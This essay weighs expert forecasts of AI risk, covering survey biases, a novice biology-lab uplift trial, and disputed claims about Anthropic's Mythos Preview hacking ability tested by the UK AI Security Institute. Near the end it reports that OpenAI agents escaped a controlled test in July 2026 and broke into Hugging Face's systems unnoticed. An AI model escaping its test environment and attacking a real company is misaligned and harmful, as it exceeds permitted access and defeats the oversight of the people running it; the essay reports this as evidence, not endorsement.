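Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments must act under uncertainty. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and argue that a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. This works well for policies with few drawbacks, but when a policy has serious drawbacks, refusing to adopt it also implies a belief about the risk. Their own view that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the danger is also a judgement of probability, and it needs as much justification as the forecasts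 do.

Karger suggests running a calculation with both groups' figures. If both sets lead to the same decision, officials don't have to choose between them. If they lead to different decisions, as with the $80 billion rule, officials at least know that they are relying on a disputed judgement.

### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

A 1% probability of catastrophe might reflect strong evidence against it or hardly any evidence at all. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) proposes asking experts to rate the evidence for a catastrophe and the evidence against it separately. Here, *belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

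Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one marked with a star and two blank, and three unknown sides. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have one. A single probability estimate might be 1/3, the share of stars among the visible sides, but it would not show the ignorance represented by the gap between 1/6 and 4/6.

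The same method can combine experts, but the result depends on what they meant. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they have no opinion about the rest, the combined belief is the chance that at least one has good grounds for alarm:

$$1-(0.85\times 0.80)=0.32$$

If two forecasters have no evidence against a catastrophe, its plausibility is 100%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, and assign the remaining 15% and 20% to catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. They contradict each other with the remaining 0.29, which analysts can treat as ignorance (Yager's rule) or remove and scale up the rest (Dempster's rule).

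| What the experts meant by the remainder | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We don't know" | 32% | 100% |
| "No catastrophe", with conflict treated as ignorance | 3% | 32% |
| "No catastrophe", with conflict removed | 4% | 4% |

In the last row, two experts who both see a substantial danger produce a combined figure lower than either estimate, because the calculation treats 50% as the neutral starting point and so counts both 15% and 20% as reassuring. If everyone had started at 1%, two independent experts who arrived at 15% and 20% would both have found alarming evidence, and the combined figure would be 81%. In practice, AI experts have mostly read the same arguments, so neither calculation is appropriate. Lohn describes another method for shared evidence, which gives a figure close to an average.

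Lohn also shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could in theory have had the same belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, even though their probabilities were 250 times apart. They would then have disagreed only about how much evidence there was against catastrophe and how much was unknown. Their arguments suggest that they disagreed about more than this. The concerned group gave weight to the fact that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly.

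Lohn's two extra questions would be useful to a minister because they distinguish an expert who has reasons to expect safety from one who has no reason to expect disaster. The combined figures are less useful because they vary with the method, and Lohn concedes that experts may be no better at judging the strength of evidence than at judging probabilities. A plausibility near 100% could also frighten a reader who didn't realize that it reflected ignorance.

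### Who paid and who answered

Critics of the AI Impacts survey, a large poll of AI researchers, object that some of its funding came from donors concerned about the dangers of AI. Such donors may influence whom the organizers invite, how they word the questions and which results they emphasize. As with the Reactor Safety Study, the funding is a reason to inspect the work, but it doesn't show that the work contains an error.

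More specifically, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that people who reply to a survey may differ from those who don't. For example, a pollster might write to 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 think AI could be disastrous. If 30% of those 200 reply and only 10% of the others do, the pollster receives 60 worried answers and 80 unworried ones. Worried researchers then make up 43% of the replies but only 20% of the researchers contacted. The same distortion would arise even if an AI company had paid for the poll.

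The Forecasting Research Institute is open to similar suspicion because Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, paid for the nuclear study. But the superforecasters' 1% did little to help anyone who hoped for alarming results, so the funding is unlikely to explain that figure at least. The funders' caution did affect how the institute collected the biological forecasts in the tournament. Participants answered those questions, which were the closest to Clancy's subject, only once and without the months of team discussion that preceded the final AI forecasts.

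Who agreed to take part may have affected the results more than who funded the study. Karger said that three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about these dangers, so those who took part may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The most worried experts may also have stayed away, to spend their time reducing the risks.

### Forecasts of AI progress that have resolved

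By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

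| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results aren't independent, because all of them happened largely because language models improved faster than expected. Together they may be little stronger evidence than one result, which would make them between 2 and 4 times as probable on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. If they were independent, that likelihood ratio would be about 65.

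The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts overestimated it by more. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Part of their success on AI may therefore reflect a general expectation of rapid progress.

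Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did much better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than if they had simply predicted that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. One reason is that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

A dispute in 2026 raised further doubts about what such records measure. In July the institute claimed that AI models had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test. Dominus (2026) replied that, on questions where forecasters could see a market price, no forecaster with enough results to test had reliably beaten that price, though the median superforecaster and one AI system came close. A forecaster who copied the price would have done as well, but there is no such price to copy for human extinction.

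Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. This slightly weakens Clancy's argument, because if worried people generally misjudged the world, they should have done worse on the short-term questions too. It also gives little support for dismissing the sceptics. Karger had expected a muddled result, since people who disagreed about extinction had made similar short-term forecasts. The outcomes of those questions therefore provide little evidence about which group is right about extinction.

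The superforecasters' own answers suggest that the faster progress is a reason to raise their estimates. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters' under that assumption, compared with about nine times without it.

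## Estimates of AI help with biological weapons

The institute asked its forecasters to assume that AI will be able to replace human labour by 2070, which nobody can test for decades. In a 2025 study of biological weapons, it used conditions that could be settled much sooner by testing AI models. AI met at least one of these conditions within months of the survey.

### What forecasters said before the tests

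The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then repeated the estimate for each of thirteen abilities, assuming that AI had gained it.

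One of these was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. The institute also asked about a scenario, with and without safeguards, in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% |
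| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards would remove about 90% of the added risk. The generalists' answers were similar to the experts', whereas in the institute's tournament experts had been much more worried about AI than superforecasters.

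A test result worried the experts slightly more than AI that let half of non-experts make a virus, which is odd. They may have taken the test result as a sign that AI would be able to do many other things. But 1.25% and 1.5% are so close that it would be unwise to treat them as different estimates.

These figures are also judgements, because there have been almost no sophisticated modern biological attacks to count, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out. Waiting wouldn't help much either, because ten years without such an epidemic would be only 1.13 times as likely if the yearly risk were 0.3% as if it were 1.5%.

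Most of the experts expected AI to gain these abilities between 2030 and 2040. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, the non-profit that developed the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched them by April 2025.

### How people escape their own conditional forecasts

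An expert who goes from 0.3% to 1.5% on the assumption that AI passes a test has stated a likelihood ratio for that result:

$$\frac{0.015/0.985}{0.003/0.997}\approx 5$$

The expert is saying that a pass is about five times as likely if an epidemic is coming as if it isn't. Mahoney's reviewers could decide how good a method was after seeing whether they liked the result. An expert who has written down the 1.5% can't do this as easily, because anyone can compare what the expert says about the test afterwards with what the expert said it would mean.

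But a later survey suggests that people didn't hold to the forecast, or at least that the new respondents didn't share it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. They ran the survey at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists and used a slightly broader definition of the disaster. The median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' estimate without the test result.

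The two surveys had different mixes of people, and some of the later respondents may not have known about o3. Others may have doubted that the test mattered. That doubt is reasonable, since answering questions about experiments isn't the same as doing them, but it was just as reasonable before o3 passed. Someone who had said 1.5% and raised the objection only afterwards would be changing the likelihood ratio because they disliked the conclusion.

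New evidence about the test is a better reason to depart from a conditional forecast. Suppose an expert forecast a yearly risk of 1.5% if AI passed the test. The expert thought a pass would mean a 50% chance that AI gave novices real help in a laboratory, and put the yearly risk at 2.7% if it did and 0.3% if it didn't. If a laboratory trial then lowers the chance of real help to 10%, the expert's estimate should fall to 0.54%. The expert still agrees with the original forecast, which they made before anyone knew the trial's result.

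### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of *uplift*, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it. In the summer of 2025, the team gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the work of making a virus. A random half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The others could use the internet but not AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

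The team had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed three core tasks. Parry's team had asked 77 respondents to predict that share.

| | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virologists' median forecast | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 16% | 8% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 27% | 12% |
| **Actual result** | **5.2% (4 of 77)** | **6.6% (5 of 76)** |

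The virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the novices most, but only 17 virologists took part and the differences between groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, helped fund the trial and benefits from a finding that AI gives little help. This conflict of interest is less of a concern because the funders didn't control the design and the staff who judged the participants' work didn't know who had used AI.

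### Why both sides can cite the result

A believer might think there is an 80% chance that AI doubles the share of novices who finish and a 20% chance that it makes no difference, while a sceptic might think the reverse. If we use the base rate that best fits the data under each hypothesis, the main result is about 2.6 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the share. The sceptic should therefore lower the probability of doubling from 20% to 9%, and the believer should lower it from 80% to 61%, which still leaves the believer reasonable grounds to think that AI helps.

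So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, notes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

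Because so few people had finished, the team added an analysis that combined all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made a novice about 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Believers can cite this estimate and the model's 85.5% probability that AI helps. Sceptics can reply that the interval includes 1, meaning no effect, and that its upper end makes a very large effect unlikely. The estimate does little to settle the disagreement, since 1.42 is, in proportional terms, almost exactly halfway between no effect and a doubling.

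The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the AI group had a higher completion rate than the other group. This finding has a similar problem, because a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has already done the first four, so one early advantage can show up in many of the 21 results.

Three months after their first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's result and asked again about an outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so the trial may not explain the whole change. Because the trial was small, a small fall is about right. The nine increases are harder to explain, unless those forecasters had expected AI to do even worse or found the other forecasts persuasive.

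### Developers' precautionary classifications

By the time of the trial, some AI companies were already taking precautions without proof that their models were dangerous. From July 2025, OpenAI treated its most capable models as if they had crossed its threshold for biological risk, although it had not shown that they had. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. High scores on tests such as SecureBio's influenced these decisions.

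A company that says "we can't rule it out" gives a reason to act but little information about how likely the danger is. If leaving out a necessary safeguard would do 50 times as much harm as adding an unnecessary one, the company should add the safeguard whenever the chance of needing it is above 2%. Outsiders who know only that the company added it can't tell whether the company thought that chance was 3% or 90%.

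In the source model, a company's announcement of precautions is therefore weak evidence that its AI has crossed the threshold. If a company would always announce precautions for an AI that had crossed it, and would also announce them for 60% of those that hadn't, the likelihood ratio is about 1.7. A reader who saw a 10% chance that the AI had crossed the threshold should raise that to about 16%. The company's interests don't make the evidence much clearer, because they point both ways. Precautions take months of engineering and annoy scientists whose legitimate questions the AI refuses to answer, so announcing them is partly against the company's interest. But customers also learn from the announcement that the AI is very capable.

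A post by one of the trial's senior authors (METR, 2026) explains why companies can't just wait for better evidence. A trial takes many weeks to run, while a company typically has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new leading models came out while this trial was running. The post suggests running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. This approach works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model.

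A company can also make the opposite mistake and treat weak evidence as proof of safety. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether novices planning a biological weapon got more help from its new model than from an existing one, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work. The company says that the study wasn't statistically significant and that one participant's result was far from the rest, and so "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". That conclusion doesn't follow, because a study too small to detect a difference can't show that there isn't one, and comparing two AI models shows at most which of them helps more. Reflection used the result as one input to its judgement of the model's risk, and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

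### The dispute over hands-on skill

Many biosecurity specialists think the companies' tests measure the wrong thing. They see the main obstacle as *tacit knowledge*, the skill people gain through laboratory work and can't easily put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) argues that what a person can do in the laboratory matters more than an AI model's score on a computer test. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale similarly told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent isn't as simple as having the right genetic material.

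In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that a project with seven steps, each with a 50% chance of working, succeeds less than 1% of the time. AI that helps with only some of the steps will leave the overall chance of success very low.

The overall chance of success depends on how many steps AI helps with. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at one step, the overall chance would rise from 0.8% to 1.1%. If it did so at all seven, the overall chance would be about 9%. The 9% figure is probably too high, because people who do well at one step tend to do well at the others, so AI makes less difference to them. Hong and colleagues' model gives an uplift of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, rather than 2.9, which is 1.42 cubed.

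In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives people a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who succeeded at difficult chemical work. His case shows that such work can be done, but not how many people tried and failed. Skill in chemistry may also be easier to acquire than skill in virology.

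The trial produced evidence for both sides. On the task people had expected to depend most on tacit knowledge, 55% of the novices succeeded without AI, far more than the team had anticipated. But participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any AI model, as one would expect if they needed to see the work done.

The models' mistakes were also part of the problem. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a study by SecureBio and RAND, examined how much this had mattered. The researchers reviewed the AI group's laboratory notebooks and conversations for one of the core tasks, which began with planning that participants could do entirely on a computer.

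The original analysis had counted 56 people as getting the first part of the plan right. Only 12 of them completed the task, so it looked as though most had failed for lack of practical skill. The notebooks told a different story:

| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Worked from a wrong plan | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 |
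| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, the success rate was 41% rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that led to wrong plans and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

SecureBio developed the test that the trial seemed to undermine, so it has an interest in this dispute. The 41% success rate may also be too high for novices in general, because people who got the plan right may have been better in the laboratory too. Still, the notebooks are much better evidence than a general complaint that the trial was unfair, and another trial could disprove the claim about newer models. The argument that hands-on skill is a barrier is weaker but still holds, since more than half the people with a workable plan failed.

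The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points to a similar gap between computer work and laboratory work. It cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it on biology tasks done on a computer. It also suggests that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, which would mean both sides have been arguing about the wrong group.

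### What a larger trial would have to find

By early November 2026 nobody had published a trial of this size with newer models. The forecasters had already said that their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if such a trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, and to 1.3% if half of the AI group succeeded. The experts in the earlier study gave nearly the same estimate, 1.25%, for a world where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Forecasters seem to treat practical success more consistently than they treat test scores.

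The forecasters didn't expect a result like that. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The size of trial needed depends heavily on which result the trial is meant to detect. The table assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
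| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 20% | About 75 |
| 6% | 12% | About 350 |
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |

The first row is the 15-point gain that METR gives as an example of a result with clearer policy implications, and a repeat of the original trial could probably detect it. The second is the doubling that divided the believer and the sceptic, and detecting it would take more than four times as many people as the original trial had. The third is roughly what the forecasters expected, and no practical trial could distinguish it from no effect. If the forecasters are right, another trial of the same size would not settle the disagreement. Giving participants more time would help, because more of them would finish and chance would affect the results less.

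The two sides would also have to agree beforehand which models to use and how much practice participants get with them. The 2025 participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. If the results showed that AI helped little, a believer could blame either of these. If they showed that it helped a lot, a sceptic could dismiss them because the organizers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

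Trials are more credible when the people running them have no stake in the result. In the autumn of 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, partly to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the government is providing £100 million and that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. The lab isn't fully independent, because up to two-thirds of its money comes from companies whose products it may assess. It could partly make up for this by publishing its methods, and what it would count as a worrying result, before each trial.

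The safeguards in the 2025 forecasts may take effect before anyone runs a larger trial. In autumn 2025 the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a headline from *Science* in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. If the rules work, they could lower the risk of an epidemic even if AI becomes much more helpful to novices. The absence of an epidemic in 2028 would then be very weak evidence of who had been right about AI.

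## Claims about AI hacking ability in 2026

Testers can check an AI model's hacking ability by giving it a simulated network and watching what it does, whereas nobody can safely test whether AI would help someone start an epidemic. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was dangerously good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model. In July, AI agents belonging to Anthropic's rival OpenAI broke into the systems of a real business. People who doubted Anthropic's claim could therefore compare it with an independent test and, later, with an actual intrusion.

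### What Anthropic claimed and published

On 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) claimed that AI models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers in. Anthropic's model Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company didn't release the model to the public, but gave access to eleven partners, including Microsoft and Apple, and to more than 40 other organizations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools.

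Anthropic staff published the supporting evidence the same day in a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They described a few flaws in detail, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Outsiders could check these flaws because the software's maintainers had already fixed them. But more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, and Anthropic withheld their details so that attackers couldn't use them. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify.

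The claim of "thousands" relied on a sample. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the remaining reports were as good, the model had found over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more that were nearly as serious. If the 198 reports were typical, the rate of agreement across all the reports would probably be between about 84 and 93%. But they may not have been typical, because Anthropic sent the contractors the most serious findings first, and those may have been easier to rate.

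Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticized this extrapolation but made its own mistake. It contrasted the "thousands" with ten severe results from what it called a test of 7,000 pieces of software. Those results came from a separate exercise, which covered about 1,000 software projects through 7,000 entry points.

Another widely repeated figure was that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser's code, compared with two by Anthropic's previous model. A security blog post, flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, traced the number to the company's 244-page description of the model. The 181 successes came from 250 attempts on a version of the code without some of the browser's usual protections. The previous model had found the flaws, and Firefox's developers had already fixed them. Nearly all the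 successes used the same two flaws, and when Anthropic removed those two, the success rate fell from 72% to 4%. The result shows that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit two flaws that its predecessor had almost always failed to exploit, but it is much weaker evidence of how many flaws in Firefox the model could exploit.

The blog also objected that the announcement, the technical post and the long description all came from Anthropic and cited one another, so a reader who read all three still had only one source.

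However, Anthropic did make it possible to catch some kinds of bluff later. It published *hashes* (short digital fingerprints) of secret reports and promised to release each report within 135 days of notifying the software's maintainers. If the company changed a report in the meantime, the fingerprint would no longer match. A hash can't show that a report describes a real flaw, but a company with nothing to reveal would take a considerable risk by publishing a hash.

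### Who believed it and who dismissed it

Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist who usually writes about foreign affairs, called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign". He thought any criminal could hack major infrastructure if the model became widely available. The passages from his column quoted in Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* mostly repeat the company's claims and add no separate evidence, so Friedman seems to have trusted the company. According to Forecast International's *Anthropic’s “Mythos” Strikes Fear in the Hearts of Cyber Defenders* (2026), Anthropic reportedly briefed senior American officials at the government's cybersecurity agency and its centre for AI standards, who, unlike newspaper readers, could at least ask the company questions.

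Other people dismissed the claim because of who had made it. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI in 2025, compared Anthropic to the boy who cried wolf. Newport, a computer scientist, concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" what AI companies say until somebody can verify it. The source model gives nearly the same result for a source that has a strong interest and is little trusted, since the likelihood ratio can be as low as 1.3.

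In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus, a critic of Anthropic, traced a pattern of "scare, hype, release" to 2019, when OpenAI at first held back an early language model called GPT-2. Several of the people behind that announcement later led Anthropic. GPT-2 did no obvious catastrophic harm after its release, so it is reasonable to count the warning as a false alarm, but one false alarm can't justify ignoring another warning seven years later.

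Newport also made arguments that didn't depend on the source. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known vulnerabilities they gave it, and Anthropic's previous model had already found over 500 unknown ones. On a standard test, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and its predecessor 66.6%, which Newport called incremental progress. But the new model failed about half as often, so it would be just as accurate to call the progress large.

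Newport's other evidence was weak because he had counted one experiment three times. He cited an experiment by the security company AISLE in which small, cheap models found the same flaws as Mythos Preview, a similar report from the head of the AI company Hugging Face, and the opinion of the security expert Bruce Schneier. A reader pointed out in a comment that the head of Hugging Face had been describing AISLE's experiment, and that Schneier had cited it too.

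AISLE's experiment also gave the small models an easier task. They were shown the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, while Mythos Preview had to search whole programs. AISLE said its results were an upper bound on what the small models could do unaided. It also had an interest in the answer, since it sells AI security services and argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model.

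In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Schneier (2026) judged the claim separately from its source. He called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating it uncritically, but he had no doubt that AI would transform hacking. He thought this might have happened already or might happen in six months. A couple of weeks earlier, he had written about AI that was superhumanly good at finding and exploiting flaws. The announcement fitted what he already believed from seeing what earlier models had done, so his distrust of Anthropic gave him little reason to change his mind.

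Some software developers could judge the claims by results. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, reported that a Mythos scan of curl, the widely used data-transfer tool whose development he leads, found a single vulnerability. In an extract on the link-sharing site bubbles.town, he concludes that the excitement had been "primarily marketing" and says he saw no evidence of a great advance over earlier tools. But OffSeq's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* attributes this result to curl already being unusually secure. Earlier AI tools had found more problems in it than Mythos did. If developers had fixed nearly everything those tools found, even a perfect tool would have had little left to find. A fairer comparison would run the old and new tools on the same unrepaired version of the code.

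By contrast, Mozilla's Firefox developers made 271 of the fixes in their April release with Mythos Preview, more than 20 times their monthly average, according to Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. The page is promotional, but the developers had to decide that each flaw was worth their time. Their fixes are therefore better evidence than the partners' launch statements, none of which mentioned a specific flaw. The partners had also received free use of the model, which made up $100 million of the $104 million that Anthropic had committed to the project. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* repeats a later count of more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, but that count also came from the project itself.

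### Whether withholding the model was evidence

Anthropic gave up sales by not releasing Mythos Preview. This is a reason to take its warning more seriously, because a company that didn't believe its own warning would normally choose to sell the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a full description of a model without putting that model on sale.

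But withholding the model also benefited Anthropic. Marcus pointed out that the company's valuation jumped afterwards. The limited release was also partly a way to sell the model, because partners who had used up their free credits would pay five times the price of the previous model. While the public couldn't use the model, few people could show that it was less impressive than Anthropic said.

As with companies' precautions against biological weapons, a decision to withhold a model is weak evidence of danger if the company would often withhold a harmless one too. If 80% of companies would withhold a dangerous model and 20% a harmless one, the likelihood ratio is 4. If the publicity is so valuable that 60% would withhold a harmless one, the ratio falls to about 1.3. Schneier noted that OpenAI soon announced that its own model was just as frightening and wouldn't be released to the public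 either. By then OpenAI had seen how much attention Anthropic got, so its decision was weaker evidence of danger than Anthropic's.

Even a costly decision shows only what the company believed. If Anthropic's staff had sincerely overestimated the model, they would have withheld it too.

Two months later, Anthropic added safeguards and offered the technology to the public. Marcus took this as proof that the fear had been a sales technique, but Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to sell models this capable, once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous uses. It would have released the model at some point whether it had told the truth or exaggerated, so the release barely helps to show which it did. Evidence that the safeguards were useless and that no harm followed anyway would have been more informative.

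### The AI Security Institute's tests

AISI had not made the claims about Mythos Preview and had no product to sell. It may gain some importance if AI seems dangerous, and it depends on companies for early access to their models, but it had much less at stake in this result than Anthropic did.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours.

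Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack. It did so in 3 of its 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In later tests, the institute recorded 6 complete attacks in 10 attempts.

A single success shows that the model can finish the attack, but ten attempts are too few to measure how often it does. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The rise from three to six could also be luck, since a difference at least that large would appear more than a third of the time if the true rate had stayed the same.

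The simulation's length also helps explain why Newport saw incremental progress where Friedman saw a leap. As in the seven-step bioweapon project, small gains at each step multiply. If all 32 steps must succeed and are independent, a model with a 90% chance of success at each step will complete the attack only 3% of the time, while one with a 96% chance will complete it 27% of the time.

AISI acknowledged that its test networks had no defenders watching for intruders and lacked security software that real companies often use. The model also wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. It failed to complete a second simulation, of a network that included industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is little evidence of how it would handle the equipment. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once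 it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

The institute also didn't check the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported. It confirmed that Mythos Preview was very capable, which made the rest of Anthropic's account more believable, but someone could still doubt the number of flaws.

Few people who had taken a public position seem to have changed it because of these tests. Schneier already expected models to reach this level. The flyingpenguin post quoted Anthropic's summary of apparently the same simulations, including the caveats. It said that a student with standard tools could have beaten such weak targets since 2008. Marcus didn't mention AISI's tests in June. The result fit both sides' positions, because believers had predicted an unprecedented success and sceptics had predicted that it would come against an easy target.

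The tests were more useful to people who had no firm view. Someone might have started out thinking there was a 20% chance that a leading model could carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network. Anthropic's claim, with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise that to only about 25%. The three complete attacks in AISI's tests would leave little reason for doubt, unless the person thought the institute was dishonest or had built a very unrealistic network.

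### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, without either company knowing at first. Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models, and its head had relayed AISLE's findings in April. The intrusion didn't contradict his claim that cheap models could do much of what Mythos Preview did, because he hadn't said that hacking by AI was harmless.

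Unlike AISI's tests, the incident had a real company as its target. Because it involved OpenAI's models, it supported the general claim about leading AI models more than Anthropic's claims about its own. It also provided little evidence of how often such attacks would succeed, just as Three Mile Island proved that a kind of accident could happen without establishing its rate.

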